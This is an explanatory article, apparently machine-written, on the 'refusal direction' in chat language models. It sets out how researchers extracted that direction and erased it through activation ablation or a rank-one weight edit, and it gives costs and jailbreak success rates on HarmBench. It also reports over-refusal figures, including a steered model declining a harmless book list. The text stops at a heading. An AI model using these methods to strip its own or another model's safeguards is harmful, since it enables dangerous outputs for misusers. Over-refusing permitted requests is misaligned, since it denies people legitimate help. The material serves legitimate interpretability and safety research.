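# The Refusal Direction in Language Models and the Removal of Safety Behavior

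## Refusal training and the inside of a chat model

The refusal direction is a direction in a chat language model's internal activity that controls whether the model refuses a request. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) found one in each of 13 open chat models in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*. Erasing it largely stopped the models from refusing harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones too.

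### From base model to chat model

Every chat model starts as a base model, a network trained only to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) in a very large body of text. *Index SLM Technical Report* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), for example, describes the full construction of Index-1.9B, a small model from the Chinese video company Bilibili. Its base version was trained on 2.8 trillion tokens of mostly Chinese and English text. Because a base model continues text, it may answer a question or produce four more in the same style. It responds to harmful questions in much the same way.

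Developers then turn the base model into a chat model, usually in two steps. In the first, supervised fine-tuning (SFT), they collect requests with good replies and adjust the model's parameters to make those replies more probable. For a harmful request, the good reply is a refusal. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026), a comparison of training methods, describes SFT as "pure imitation learning". Its training mix, for example, combined 16,000 harmless prompts with 4,000 from a safety dataset called BeaverTails.

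Preference optimization uses pairs of replies. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the OpenAI paper that introduced InstructGPT, used human labelers' comparisons of the model's outputs as a reward signal for reinforcement learning. Many open models are now trained with direct preference optimization (DPO), which raises the probability of the preferred reply relative to the rejected one without a separate reward model.

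Safety training is ordinary fine-tuning that includes safety pairs, in which the preferred reply is a refusal. Li and colleagues tried both human-written refusals and refusals the model generated when instructed to refuse. The human-written ones were improbable under the fine-tuned model, and training the model on them inflated its refusal rate and made it forget other skills. The model's own refusals had neither side effect, so the team used those.

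The usual side effect of refusal training is over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests. *Residual Stream Analysis of Overfitting And Structural Disruptions* (2026) reports that safety fine-tuning blocks over 95% of unsafe prompts on some benchmarks, but also shows a small Llama model refusing a benign prompt. To address over-refusal, Meta collected "borderline prompts", which resemble adversarial requests but deserve a helpful reply, and trained on them alongside adversarial prompts (*The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, 2024).

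In *How I Aligned Your Model*, Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag (2026) measured the change from base to chat model in five families of open models. The first pair of columns gives the percentage of harmful requests, in several languages, that the model answered unsafely. The second pair gives the percentage of harmless requests that it refused.

| Model family | Unsafe answers, base | Unsafe answers, chat | Harmless refused, base | Harmless refused, chat |
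|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 19.8 | 0.8 | 2.1 | 4.6 |
| Apertus | 12.2 | 0.7 | 2.1 | 82.6 |
| Olmo 3 | 5.7 | 2.1 | 3.0 | 52.5 |
| Qwen3.5 | 1.5 | 0.3 | 27.9 | 79.8 |
| Apertus v1.5 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 3.6 | 83.2 |

The base models of Qwen3.5 and Apertus v1.5 already gave few unsafe answers, which does not fit easily with the view that safety comes only from fine-tuning. One possible reason is that their pretraining included chat data, though this is a guess. Some base models are now trained this way. Li and colleagues mixed instruction data into the last phase of Index-1.9B's pretraining, and they note that public reports rarely state whether other developers do the same.

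Not every training step makes a model safer. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) tracks the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 through its released stages on SORRY-Bench, a set of harmful requests. The unsafe rate was 39.0% for the base model and 3.0% after SFT. DPO raised it again, and the rate for the final instruct model, after reinforcement learning, was 3.9%. Training on general preference data can reduce refusal more noticeably. In *Similar Models Learn Differently* (2026), DPO on votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where users choose between two models' replies, lowered the refusal rates of two versions of a model by 6.8 and 9.1 percentage points, averaged over three safety test sets.

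All this training ends up as parameter values, and in an open-weight model anyone can download, inspect and edit those values. A customer of a closed model sends and receives text, while someone with a copy of the weights can also pause the calculation, read the intermediate numbers, overwrite them and let it continue, or change the parameters and save the altered model. They can also drop the system prompt, which is the set of standing instructions that a developer puts before a conversation. Researchers knew before 2024 that a little fine-tuning on harmful examples undoes safety training. The refusal direction matters because removing it requires no further training.

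### One pass through the network

To produce one token of a reply, the model makes one forward pass. A tokenizer first cuts the text into tokens from a fixed vocabulary, which in Index-1.9B has 65,029 entries. The model looks up a learned vector for each token, its embedding, here a list of 2,048 numbers. Those vectors then go through 36 layers, and each layer adds something to them. *Component and Dimension Sparsity in Transformer Refusal Mechanisms* (2026) gives the step in its simplest form:

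$$x_i^{(l+1)} = x_i^{(l)} + a_i^{(l)} + m_i^{(l)}$$

Here $x_i^{(l)}$ is the vector at token position $i$ after $l$ layers, $a$ is the output of the layer's attention heads, and $m$ is the output of its multilayer perceptron (MLP), a small feed-forward network. The formula leaves out some normalization. Attention moves information between tokens by combining information from the current and earlier positions. The MLP processes each position separately.

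The running vector $x$ is the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) popularized this view of the transformer, the type of network behind nearly all current language models. In this account, the stream is the sum of the original embedding and everything the layers so far have added, and it does no processing of its own. Each layer takes its input from the stream through a linear map and adds its output back through another. Whatever one layer adds therefore stays available to all later layers, unless one of them adds its negative. Changing the stream at one point changes the input of every layer after it.

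After the last layer, another linear map turns the vector at the final position into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and a softmax converts the scores to probabilities. The system picks a token, appends it to the text and runs again. Arditi and colleagues always took the most probable token, which makes the output repeatable.

Chat software puts each request in a chat template before passing it to the model. The template adds a marker before the request to open the user's turn, and markers after it to close that turn and open the assistant's. The tokens between the request and the reply are called post-instruction tokens, and they are the same for every request. In Qwen's template, they are an end marker, a line break, a start marker, the word "assistant" and another line break.

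Attention reaches only backward, so the vectors at the template tokens after the request can draw on the entire request, and the model computes the first word of its reply from the last of these vectors. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, tested how much refusal depends on these tokens by leaving them out. On AdvBench, a set of plainly harmful instructions, the refusal rate fell from 96.0% to 58.9% for Llama 3 8B, from 98.0% to 81.3% for Qwen2 7B, and from 100% to 85.3% for Llama 2 7B. The models still refused most of the instructions, so refusal doesn't depend entirely on the template, but the template is a sensible place to look for a refusal signal.

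### What it means for a concept to be a direction

The individual numbers in a residual stream vector need not mean anything. Elhage and colleagues point out that rotating the whole space, along with every matrix that acts on it, would not change the model's outputs. Researchers have long looked for concepts in directions instead, meaning particular combinations of all the numbers. They hypothesize that the model represents a concept such as truth, sentiment or topic by how far the vector extends along one direction. They usually find this direction by comparing activations on two contrasting sets of prompts. They can also find candidate directions without labeled prompts by using sparse autoencoders, which are networks that break an activation into a few learned features.

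As a two-dimensional example, let the activation be $x = (24, 7)$ and the concept's direction be $r = (3, 4)$. The length of $r$ is $\sqrt{3^2 + 4^2} = 5$. Dividing $r$ by 5 gives $\hat{r} = (0.6, 0.8)$, which has the same direction but length one.

The dot product multiplies matching entries and adds up the results:

$$\hat{r} \cdot x = 0.6 \times 24 + 0.8 \times 7 = 20$$

So $x$ extends 20 units along $\hat{r}$. The projection is that part of $x$ written as a vector, $20\,\hat{r} = (12, 16)$. Subtracting it leaves $(12, -9)$, whose dot product with $\hat{r}$ is $7.2 - 7.2 = 0$. The remainder has nothing left along the concept's direction, and everything at right angles to it has survived untouched. In general form, removing a direction means

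$$x' = x - (\hat{r} \cdot x)\,\hat{r}$$

and this one line, applied to vectors with thousands of entries, is the operation behind most of the experiments on refusal.

Cosine similarity compares the directions of two vectors and ignores their lengths. It is the dot product divided by both lengths, here $20 / 25 = 0.8$, since $x$ has length 25. A value of 1 means the same direction, 0 a right angle, and −1 the opposite direction. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) uses it to measure how closely the activation on a given question lines up with the refusal direction. Two random directions in 2,048 dimensions typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.02 in magnitude, so even 0.2 is far more than chance.

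To show that a direction affects a model's behavior, one has to change the activation along it and see whether the reply changes. A dot product that is higher on harmful prompts than on harmless ones shows only a correlation, because the model might compute that quantity without using it to choose a reply.

### How researchers score refusal

The cheapest score looks for stock phrases. Arditi and colleagues count a reply as a refusal if it contains, anywhere and in any capitalization, one of twelve strings such as "I'm sorry", "As an AI" or "I cannot". The refusal rate is the share of replies that match. They also use a shortcut that needs no reply at all. Each model opens its refusals with a few set phrases, so one can add up the probabilities of the tokens that begin those phrases, at the point where the reply would start. With $P$ for that sum, their refusal metric is the log-odds

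$$\log \frac{P}{1 - P}$$

which is positive when a refusal is more likely than not.

Phrase matching ignores the rest of the reply, so most studies also use a second model as a judge. Arditi and colleagues used Llama Guard 2, which Meta fine-tuned to label replies safe or unsafe against a list of harm categories. The SORRY-Bench judge instead labels whether a reply fulfilled the request. According to *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026), it is a Mistral model that the benchmark's creators fine-tuned on 2,640 hand-labeled pairs of request and reply. The choice of judge can also bias the results. *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) used its own safety classifier in training, so to avoid this bias it left that classifier out of the evaluation and scored replies with a large general model and an outside classifier, WildGuard.

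Attack success rate is the share of harmful requests for which the judge finds that the model complied. Some reports subtract this rate from 100%, as *Olmo 3* (2025) does for its "refusal accuracy". The refusal rate and the attack success rate need not add up to 100%, because a reply can be neither a refusal nor harmful. For example, when asked for proof that the Earth is flat, one altered Llama 3 model in Arditi and colleagues' tests explained that it is round. Residual refusal is the share of harmful requests that a model still refuses after someone has tried to remove refusal, and over-refusal is the share of harmless requests that it refuses.

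Four collections of prompts recur throughout the research:

- JailbreakBench has 100 harmful instructions in ten categories, from malware to privacy, along with 100 benign ones.
- HarmBench is a larger benchmark of harmful requests with its own classifier as judge; studies of refusal mostly use its "standard behaviors", which need no extra context.
- Alpaca is a public dataset of everyday instructions, such as putting a sentence into the negative, and serves as the harmless comparison.
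- XSTest checks for over-refusal with 250 safe prompts, many of which sound dangerous, and sets 200 unsafe ones beside them.

Current open models, when unmodified, rarely comply with the plain English requests in HarmBench. Neuwinger and colleagues measured attack success rates of 0.5% for Qwen3.5-27B, 6.5% for Gemma-4-31B and 13.0% for Llama-3.3-70B. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B complied with none of the harmful requests, but it also refused 31.8% of the harmless counterparts the team built from the same sentences, compared with 3.5% for Qwen3.5-27B. These over-refusal figures may be too high, since human raters agreed with only 65% of the "harmless" labels.

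## The refusal direction: definition and causal tests

The team that found the refusal direction first searched for a "refusal circuit", the particular attention heads and neurons that together produce a refusal. *Refusal in LLMs is mediated by a single direction*, a preview they posted online in April 2024, reports that they found a rough outline of the circuit but learned little from it, so they began studying what these components write into the residual stream instead. They hypothesized that many different harmful requests all produce one intermediate feature, and that the model refuses when this feature is present. If so, erasing the feature should stop the model from refusing, and inserting it should make the model refuse harmless requests.

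### Extracting the direction

Arditi and colleagues began with 128 harmful instructions, from AdvBench and similar collections, and 128 harmless ones from Alpaca. They ran each model on both sets and recorded the residual stream at every layer and every post-instruction token. For each layer $l$ and token position $i$, they averaged the activations over the harmful instructions to get $\mu$, averaged them over the harmless instructions to get $\nu$, and subtracted:

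$$r_i^{(l)} = \mu_i^{(l)} - \nu_i^{(l)}$$

This vector is the difference-in-means. It points from the harmless average to the harmful one, and its length is the distance between them.

Averaging cancels most of what is specific to individual requests, such as their topic or wording, but it keeps anything that differs consistently between the two sets. If the harmful instructions were shorter on average, for example, the vector would probably contain some information about length as well as harm.

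The procedure gives one candidate for each combination of layer and position, so a model with 32 layers and five post-instruction tokens has 160. To choose among them, Arditi and colleagues tried every candidate on 32 more harmful and 32 more harmless instructions, using the log-odds refusal metric. They took the candidate whose removal lowered refusal of the harmful instructions the most, provided that it also met three conditions:

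- Adding it made the model refuse harmless instructions.
- Removing it hardly changed the model's next-token probabilities on harmless instructions.
- It didn't come from the last layers, which are so close to the output that a direction there might only block particular words.

The selected vector is therefore the best of many candidates at stopping and inducing refusals, the same two effects that the main experiments test. Those experiments use new prompts, so its success isn't an accident of the selection set. But they show only that at least one such direction exists, not that any difference-in-means vector would work. The preview is somewhat reassuring because the team chose its vector only for its ability to stop refusals, and it also induced them.

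One could also train a classifier to tell the two sets apart and use the classifier's direction. EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group, gives a theoretical reason for preferring the difference-in-means when adding a vector. Suppose the label "harmful" only roughly matches the model's own concept, which the model computes from the activation $x$ with an unknown linear function, $\beta \cdot x + c$. The only other assumption is that this function predicts the researchers' labels better than a constant guess would.

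It follows that $\beta \cdot r > 0$. If $\beta \cdot r$ were zero or negative, the readout would be no higher on average for harmful prompts than for harmless ones, and under the usual convex loss functions such a readout can't do better than a constant. Adding $r$ therefore always raises the model's own readout. Adding any other direction would lower some readout that fits the assumption. The theorem guarantees only the sign of the effect, and it assumes that the model's readout of the concept is linear.

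### Earlier steering methods

One of the project's supervisors later said that people often wrongly credit the paper with introducing steering vectors, which researchers add to a model's activations to change its behavior. The extraction method and both interventions have precedents from 2023.

*Representation Engineering* (2023) proposed a general program for reading concepts from a model's activations and using those activations to control the model. Its usual method takes the differences between activations on paired prompts and uses principal component analysis to find the direction along which they vary most. The paper also describes four kinds of evidence for a direction. Correlation experiments check whether the direction predicts the concept, and manipulation experiments strengthen or suppress the direction to look for an effect. Removing the direction tests whether it is necessary,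 and removing the concept completely before restoring only the direction tests whether it is sufficient.

The same paper extracted a direction for harmfulness from 64 harmful and 64 harmless instructions in Vicuna 13B, an early open chat model. The direction separated new harmful and harmless instructions with over 90% accuracy. Adding it raised the refusal rate from 16% to 81% on harmful requests with an adversarial suffix, a string of text that gets the model to comply. It also reduced the share of ordinary harmless instructions that the model followed from 94% to 86%. The paper does not report whether removing the direction stops refusal.

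Contrastive activation addition is closer still. Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, used multiple-choice questions in which one answer shows a behavior and the other shows its opposite. They took most of the questions from existing Anthropic evaluation sets and had GPT-4 generate the ones on refusal and hallucination. They ran each question $p$ twice, once ending in the letter $c_p$ of the answer that shows the behavior and once in the letter $c_n$ of the other. For a set $D$ of such questions, with $a_L$ for the activation at layer $L$ on the answer letter, their vector is

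$$v = \frac{1}{|D|} \sum_{D} \left[ a_L(p, c_p) - a_L(p, c_n) \right]$$

The two versions differ in a single token, so most other differences between prompts cancel. According to Panickssery and colleagues, an earlier method of this type was unreliable because it took its vector from a single pair of prompts, and averaging over hundreds of pairs reduces the noise. They added a multiple of $v$ at every token after the user's prompt.

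Panickssery and colleagues tested seven behaviors, including refusal. In the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model, the average probability of the refusing answer was 0.78 without steering, 0.86 with the vector added, and 0.56 with it subtracted. These are probabilities of choosing a letter, though. Arditi and colleagues, whose team included Panickssery, noted in a preview of their work that subtracting the vector had not got the model past its refusals when it wrote free text. They contributed a way of removing refusal that does work in free text, and evidence that it works across many models.

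### Two interventions on thirteen models

The first intervention is activation addition. While the model processes a harmless request, the researcher adds the chosen vector to the residual stream at every token position, but only at the layer $l$ where the vector came from:

$$x_i^{(l)\prime} = x_i^{(l)} + r^{(l)}$$

Adding the vector at one layer is enough, because the change carries through to all later layers. The vector keeps its original length, so adding it moves the mean of the harmless activations to the harmful mean.

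Directional ablation uses only the direction, $\hat{r} = r / \lVert r \rVert$, and subtracts the projection onto it, $x' = x - (\hat{r} \cdot x)\,\hat{r}$, at every layer and every token position. Ablating at one layer only would leave the later layers free to write the same component back. (The weights can also be edited so that no layer writes along the direction at all.)

Arditi and colleagues ran both tests on 13 chat models, from 1.8 to 72 billion parameters:

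| Family | Sizes, in billions of parameters |
|---|---|
| Qwen | 1.8, 7, 14, 72 |
| Yi | 6, 34 |
| Gemma | 2, 7 |
| Llama 2 | 7, 13, 70 |
| Llama 3 | 8, 70 |

Developers trained the Llama and Gemma models to refuse using preference optimization, but used only supervised fine-tuning for the Qwen and Yi models. This makes it less likely that the result comes from one training method.

To test whether the direction is necessary for refusal, the team gave each model the 100 harmful instructions of JailbreakBench, with and without ablating the direction. They checked the replies for stock refusal phrases and used Llama Guard 2 to judge whether they were unsafe. In every family and at every size, the models refused nearly all of the requests without ablation but rarely refused with it, and Llama Guard 2 marked many of the replies under ablation unsafe.

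To test sufficiency, the researchers added the vector to the models' activations on 100 harmless instructions from Alpaca. The models refused requests that they would normally answer. In an example from the preview, Gemma 7B declined to list five books about machine learning, saying that doing so would be unethical and potentially harmful. The researchers considered this half of the result unsurprising, given the earlier work on Vicuna.

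Their sufficiency test is looser than the one *Representation Engineering* describes. They add the vector to an intact model, so it acts together with everything else the model computes about a request. The test shows that adding the vector is enough to make an otherwise normal model refuse.

### What "mediates" claims

A mediator is a variable through which a cause has its effect. The claim here is that a harmful request causes a refusal through the component along $\hat{r}$. Removing the component stops the model from refusing harmful requests, and setting it high makes the model refuse harmless ones. These tests are much stronger evidence than a correlation, because they change only the activation and keep the prompt the same.

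The claim doesn't imply that the direction is unique, since other directions might pass the same two tests. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that different types of refusal have distinct directions that share a large component.

Ablation's success also doesn't show where in the network the decision to refuse happens, because ablation changes every layer and every token. Even the success of a narrow edit can be misleading. *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* (2025) reports a case in which localizing truthfulness to 16 attention heads failed, despite what looked like strong evidence: editing those heads made the model about as truthful as fine-tuning the whole network did.

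A change in refusal also does not show what a direction represents. In *Representation Engineering*, adding a direction for happiness to a Llama 2 chat model raised its compliance with 500 harmful instructions from 0% to 100%. This is weak evidence that the model refuses because it represents too little happiness. The evidence for the refusal direction is stronger, because removing it and adding it both have the predicted effect, but these tests still measure only how the direction affects replies.

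In the preview, the team also plotted activations at the last token. The first principal component alone separated harmful from harmless prompts, and beyond a certain layer it matched the difference-in-means direction. The team called this strong evidence that refusal is one-dimensional. It seems weaker evidence than the interventions, because activations from two contrasting sets of prompts will often vary most along the line between the sets, whether or not that direction affects the model's behavior.

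### Why zero may be the wrong value

Directional ablation sets the component along $\hat{r}$ to zero, which makes sense only if a component of zero corresponds to no refusal. A two-dimensional example shows how this assumption can fail. Suppose the mean activation is $(5, 4)$ on harmful prompts and $(2, 0)$ on harmless ones. The difference-in-means is $(3, 4)$, which has length 5, so $\hat{r} = (0.6, 0.8)$.

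The harmful mean has a component of $0.6 \times 5 + 0.8 \times 4 = 6.2$ along this direction, and the harmless mean has one of $0.6 \times 2 = 1.2$. Ablation subtracts both in full:

$$(5, 4) - 6.2\,(0.6, 0.8) = (1.28, -0.96)$$

$$(2, 0) - 1.2\,(0.6, 0.8) = (1.28, -0.96)$$

Ablation moves the two means to the same point. This happens in any number of dimensions, because the means differ only by $r$ and ablation removes everything along $r$. As a result, no linear classifier can beat a constant guess at telling the two classes apart, as EleutherAI's earlier work on concept erasure proved for any classes whose means coincide.

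But ablation also moves the mean of ordinary, harmless activations, from $(2, 0)$ to the shared point $(1.28, -0.96)$, where the model may rarely or never operate.

Marshall, Scherlis and Belrose (2024), in *Refusal in LLMs Is an Affine Function*, make this objection in general form. Typical activations are often far from the origin, and the typical level of most behaviors in a network isn't "none", so there is no reason to treat zero as the natural resting value. An affine function is a linear function plus a constant, and the constant here is the harmless value. Their edit removes the component, puts the harmless mean's component back, and then adds as much of the difference as the researcher wants:

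$$x' = x - (\hat{r} \cdot x)\,\hat{r} + (\hat{r} \cdot \nu)\,\hat{r} + \alpha r$$

With $\alpha = 0$, the component takes its harmless value, which is 1.2 in the example. The harmful mean moves to $(1.28, -0.96) + 1.2\,(0.6, 0.8) = (2, 0)$, and the harmless mean doesn't move. With $\alpha = 1$, both means end up at $(5, 4)$. The table compares the edits on the same numbers.

| Edit | Harmful mean, from (5, 4) | Harmless mean, from (2, 0) |
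|---|---|---|
| Add the difference | (8, 8) | (5, 4) |
| Subtract the difference | (2, 0) | (−1, −4) |
| Directional ablation | (1.28, −0.96) | (1.28, −0.96) |
| Affine edit, α = 0 | (2, 0) | (2, 0) |
| Affine edit, α = 1 | (5, 4) | (5, 4) |

Subtraction moves the harmful mean exactly where intended but pushes the harmless mean well past its normal position. This is consistent with Arditi and colleagues' finding that subtraction stopped refusals about as well as ablation did but tended to make the model worse at predicting harmless text. The affine edit leaves the harmless mean in place, but it also moves individual harmless prompts with components of 2 or 0.5 to 1.2, which erases the variation among harmless prompts along the direction.

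The April preview had already used this idea to induce refusal, setting the component to its average value on harmful prompts, which is the affine edit with $\alpha = 1$. To stop refusal, it instead set the component to zero.

Marshall and colleagues tested their edit on ten open models with prompts from AdvBench and Alpaca, using Llama 3 70B to judge refusals. They wanted $\alpha$ alone to determine whether the model refuses. Plain addition can't achieve this, because at $\alpha = 0$ it changes nothing and the model still refuses harmful prompts. In their Llama 3 8B examples, the affine edit made the model answer both a harmful and a harmless prompt at $\alpha = 0$ and refuse both at $\alpha = 1$. Over many prompts, control was imperfect and worked best with values of $\alpha$ slightly below 0 and slightly above 1. On some of the other models, every form of steering worked only partly.

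The clearest evidence for the correction came from Hermes Eagle RWKV v5, which is not a transformer but a recurrent network, meaning it reads text one token at a time and carries a running state forward. Directional ablation made it output fragments of digits and letters, while the affine edit produced coherent text. Marshall and colleagues found that ablation changed the activations far too strongly in this model, unlike in Llama 2.

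Plain ablation worked well enough in the 13 transformers, presumably because the component's value on harmless prompts was close to zero or because later layers still worked despite the shift. The affine account is consistent with the original finding, since it uses the same direction and changes only the value the component is set to. *MidSteer*, a later paper on steering, proves that the standard way of steering a concept out of a model is a special case of optimal affine erasure.

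### How an adversarial suffix suppresses the direction

If the direction mediates refusal, a prompt that gets a model to comply with a harmful request may work by keeping the direction inactive. Arditi and colleagues examined this with an adversarial suffix, a gibberish-looking string found by automated search that makes the model comply when added to the end of a harmful request. They used Qwen 1.8B, for which they could find one suffix that worked across many requests.

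One experiment compared 128 harmful instructions in three versions: alone, with an adversarial suffix, and with a random suffix of the same length. At each layer, the researchers measured the cosine similarity between the refusal direction and the activation at the last token before the reply. The similarity was high for the instructions alone and with the random suffix, but the adversarial suffix reduced it sharply, to about the level of harmless instructions. Adding text to the end of a request is therefore not enough to explain the drop.

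The team then looked for the attention heads that normally produce the refusal signal that the adversarial suffix suppresses. Each head adds its output to the residual stream, so the dot product of that output with $\hat{r}$ gives the head's direct contribution to the refusal direction. The team picked the eight heads that contributed the most on harmful instructions. Without the suffix, these heads attended from the last token mainly to the words of the request. Adding the suffix shifted much of their attention to it, and their contribution along the refusal direction fell. The random suffix didn't draw attention away this way.

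On this account, some attention heads normally carry information about the request to the point where the reply begins, and the suffix works by making them attend less to the request, even though it is still in the context. The explanation is plausible and fits the causal tests, but the suffix measurements are observational. They show that attention and the refusal signal change together, which doesn't establish that the shift in attention is the whole cause.

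This result seems to conflict with the earlier one on Vicuna. A harmfulness direction there still separated harmful from harmless instructions with over 90% accuracy when an adversarial suffix was present, although the suffix prevented refusal in the vast majority of cases. The two results come from different models and measurements, which could explain the conflict. A classifier can stay accurate while the signal weakens, as long as harmful prompts still score higher than harmless ones. Alternatively, the two directions may encode different things, and a suffix may suppress refusal while the model still represents the request as harmful.

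### Limits that the team acknowledged

Arditi and colleagues describe their paper as an existence proof. Their extraction method relies on several heuristics and is probably not optimal. They also caution that the result may not hold for models they didn't test, particularly larger or proprietary models and those trained by future methods. Their suffix analysis covers one model and one suffix, and they don't regard it as a full explanation of how such suffixes work.

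The preview acknowledges that the team didn't know how the model computes the direction from the text of a request, or how later layers turn it into the words of a refusal. Gemma's reply about the machine learning books illustrates the second gap. The added vector may have directly triggered a refusal in later layers, leaving the model to make up a reason, or it may have made the model treat the request as harmful and therefore refuse.

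Arditi and colleagues took the directions they had extracted from chat models and measured them in the corresponding base models. The directions were already there, and they distinguished harmful from harmless instructions in much the same way. Safety training therefore probably built on an existing representation, and may have connected it to the act of refusing. Since base models haven't been trained specifically to refuse, the direction probably doesn't just represent "refuse" in them.

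The team uses the name "refusal direction" for convenience and makes no claim about what the direction represents. They suggest it could represent "harm" or "danger", or something with no straightforward interpretation.

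## Removing the direction from a model's weights

Directional ablation requires extra code that subtracts the component along the refusal direction at every layer and token whenever the model runs. Arditi and colleagues showed that a one-time change to the model's weights, which they call weight orthogonalization, has the same effect. The modified model runs in ordinary software, so anyone who downloads it gets a model that rarely refuses.

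### The edit and why it equals ablation

Each part of a transformer adds to the residual stream through a matrix. These are the embedding matrix, which supplies the first vector, the output matrices of the attention and MLP blocks, and, in some designs, a matrix of position embeddings. Let $W$ be any one of these matrices and $t$ its input. The product $Wt$ is a sum of the columns of $W$, each multiplied by one entry of $t$. If no column has a component along $\hat{r}$, then neither does $Wt$, whatever the input.

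The edit therefore subtracts from every column its projection onto $\hat{r}$:

$$W' = W - \hat{r}\,\hat{r}^\top W$$

Here $\hat{r}^\top W$ is a row vector of the dot products of $\hat{r}$ with each column of $W$. The formula is the same as the one for removing a direction from an activation, but applied to each column of $W$.

If $\hat{r} = (0.6, 0.8)$ and a column is $(1, 2)$, their dot product is $0.6 + 1.6 = 2.2$. The projection is therefore $2.2\,(0.6, 0.8) = (1.32, 1.76)$, and subtracting it from the column leaves $(-0.32, 0.24)$. The new column has no component along the direction, since $0.6 \times (-0.32) + 0.8 \times 0.24 = 0$. A column already at right angles to $\hat{r}$, such as $(-4, 3)$, does not change.

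Let $W$ consist of these two columns and let the input be $t = (5, 1)$. The original matrix writes $5\,(1, 2) + (-4, 3) = (1, 13)$, which has a component of 11 along $\hat{r}$. Ablating that component gives $(1, 13) - 11\,(0.6, 0.8) = (-5.6, 4.2)$. The edited matrix writes $5\,(-0.32, 0.24) + (-4, 3)$, which is also $(-5.6, 4.2)$.

The general proof takes a few lines. Write $Px$ for $x - (\hat{r} \cdot x)\,\hat{r}$, so that $W' = PW$. The operation $P$ is linear, and it doesn't change a vector that has no component along $\hat{r}$. Suppose the stream $x$ has no such component just before a block adds $Wt$ to it. Ablation after the addition gives

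$$P(x + Wt) = Px + PWt = x + W't$$

and the right-hand side is what the edited model computes with no intervention. The stream is then the same in both models, so the next block receives the same input and the argument repeats up to the last layer. It starts at the embedding, where the edited matrix already contains the ablated vectors. If a block also adds a fixed bias vector, the bias needs the same projection.

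The results for directional ablation on 13 models therefore apply to the edited models too. The objection that zero may be the wrong value for the component also applies, because the edit holds the component at zero on every prompt, harmful or not. The proof also assumes that each matrix's output is added to the residual stream unchanged. If a model rescales the output entry by entry before adding it, the edit and the ablation may not match exactly.

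The difference between $W$ and $W'$ is a column, $\hat{r}$, multiplied by a row, $\hat{r}^\top W$, so it has rank one, the lowest rank any change can have. The edit alters many of the numbers in $W$ but removes only one of the thousands of dimensions that $W$ can write to.

### Comparison with fine-tuning

The established way to undo safety training was to fine-tune the model on harmful requests paired with compliant replies. Hadley (2026), in *Guardrails Under Test*, cites work that used this method to cut the refusal rate of a 70-billion-parameter open model to about 1% for less than $200.

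Orthogonalization needs only the instructions used to find the direction and one subtraction per matrix. It doesn't require training or examples of harmful replies. Most of the computing goes into choosing among the candidate directions, which took Arditi and colleagues about an hour for the largest models. They estimate that the method costs less than $5 for a 70-billion-parameter model.

That figure is a poor guide to the largest models of 2026. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) tested the safeguards of a large open-weight model from the Chinese developer Z.ai in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, a report from the AI company Anthropic. Removing the model's refusals took them about 2,200 GPU hours and $4,400, according to ITmedia's *「AIで攻撃」が現実味を増す中で 「GLM-5.3」が示したオープンウエートモデルの危うさ*, a Japanese article on the report. A small company could still afford this.

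Fine-tuning still has one advantage over orthogonalization, which is that it does not require access to the weights. Some companies let customers fine-tune closed models, and Hadley describes a case in which ten examples and a few dollars were enough to remove such a model's safety behavior.

Arditi and colleagues argued that, because fine-tuning was already available, their method made misuse only slightly easier and didn't substantially change the risk of releasing weights. The argument was reasonable if only price is considered, but they may have underestimated how much convenience would matter, given how many people went on to use methods of this kind.

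### The HarmBench comparison

Arditi and colleagues compared the edit with other jailbreaks, which are techniques that get a model to comply with requests it would normally refuse. They used 159 standard behaviors and the classifier from HarmBench. The models date from 2023, so the results are now mainly of historical interest.

The table gives attack success rates in percent. The last column is for GCG, an automated search that builds a separate adversarial suffix for each request. The unedited models and GCG ran with each model's default system prompt.

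| Model | Unedited | Edited, default system prompt | Edited, no system prompt | GCG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.0 | 22.6 | 79.9 | 34.5 |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.5 | 6.9 | 61.0 | 28.0 |
| Llama 2 70B | 0.0 | 4.4 | 62.9 | 36.0 |
| Qwen 7B | 7.0 | 79.2 | 74.8 | 79.5 |
| Qwen 14B | 9.5 | 84.3 | 74.8 | 83.5 |
| Qwen 72B | 8.5 | 78.0 | 79.2 | not reported |

On the two smaller Qwen models, editing the weights once worked as well as GCG, which runs a new search for every request. On Llama 2 with its default system prompt, the edit did much worse than GCG. On the 13- and 70-billion-parameter versions, it also did worse than a single suffix reused across requests and models, which had success rates of 13.0% and 15.2%.

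Without the system prompt, Llama 2 7B rose from 22.6% to 79.9%, while Qwen 7B fell from 79.2% to 74.8%. An obvious explanation is the wording of the prompts. Llama 2's default system prompt contains lengthy instructions to avoid harmful, unethical or illegal content, whereas Qwen's only describes the model as a helpful assistant.

Arditi and colleagues tested this by giving the edited Qwen models Llama 2's system prompt. The success rate barely changed for the 7-billion-parameter model, at 75.5%, and fell from 84.3% to 78.0% for the 14-billion-parameter one. They then ran the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 and Qwen models under 12 conditions, most of which included some kind of safety instruction. The success rate averaged 30.0% for Llama 2 (standard deviation 23.3 points) and 76.7% for Qwen (standard deviation 5.9 points). The wording alone therefore doesn't explain the gap. Llama 2 seems to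 respond more strongly to system prompts in general, though the team says confirming this would require a more systematic study.

In Llama 2, the edit removes the refusal that a harmful request triggers by itself, but it leaves much of the effect of a system prompt that explicitly tells the model to be safe. The model may follow that instruction as it follows any other, without using the refusal direction. Or the system prompt may change the activations enough that a different direction matters, since the team extracted the refusal direction using chat templates with no system prompt. Their data don't distinguish between these explanations.

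This defense does little against someone who can delete the system prompt, but it could help a company that hosts an open model and sets the system prompt itself.

Even without a system prompt, the edited models failed on 20% to 39% of the requests, though some of these failures may have been harmless answers rather than refusals.

### How edited models spread

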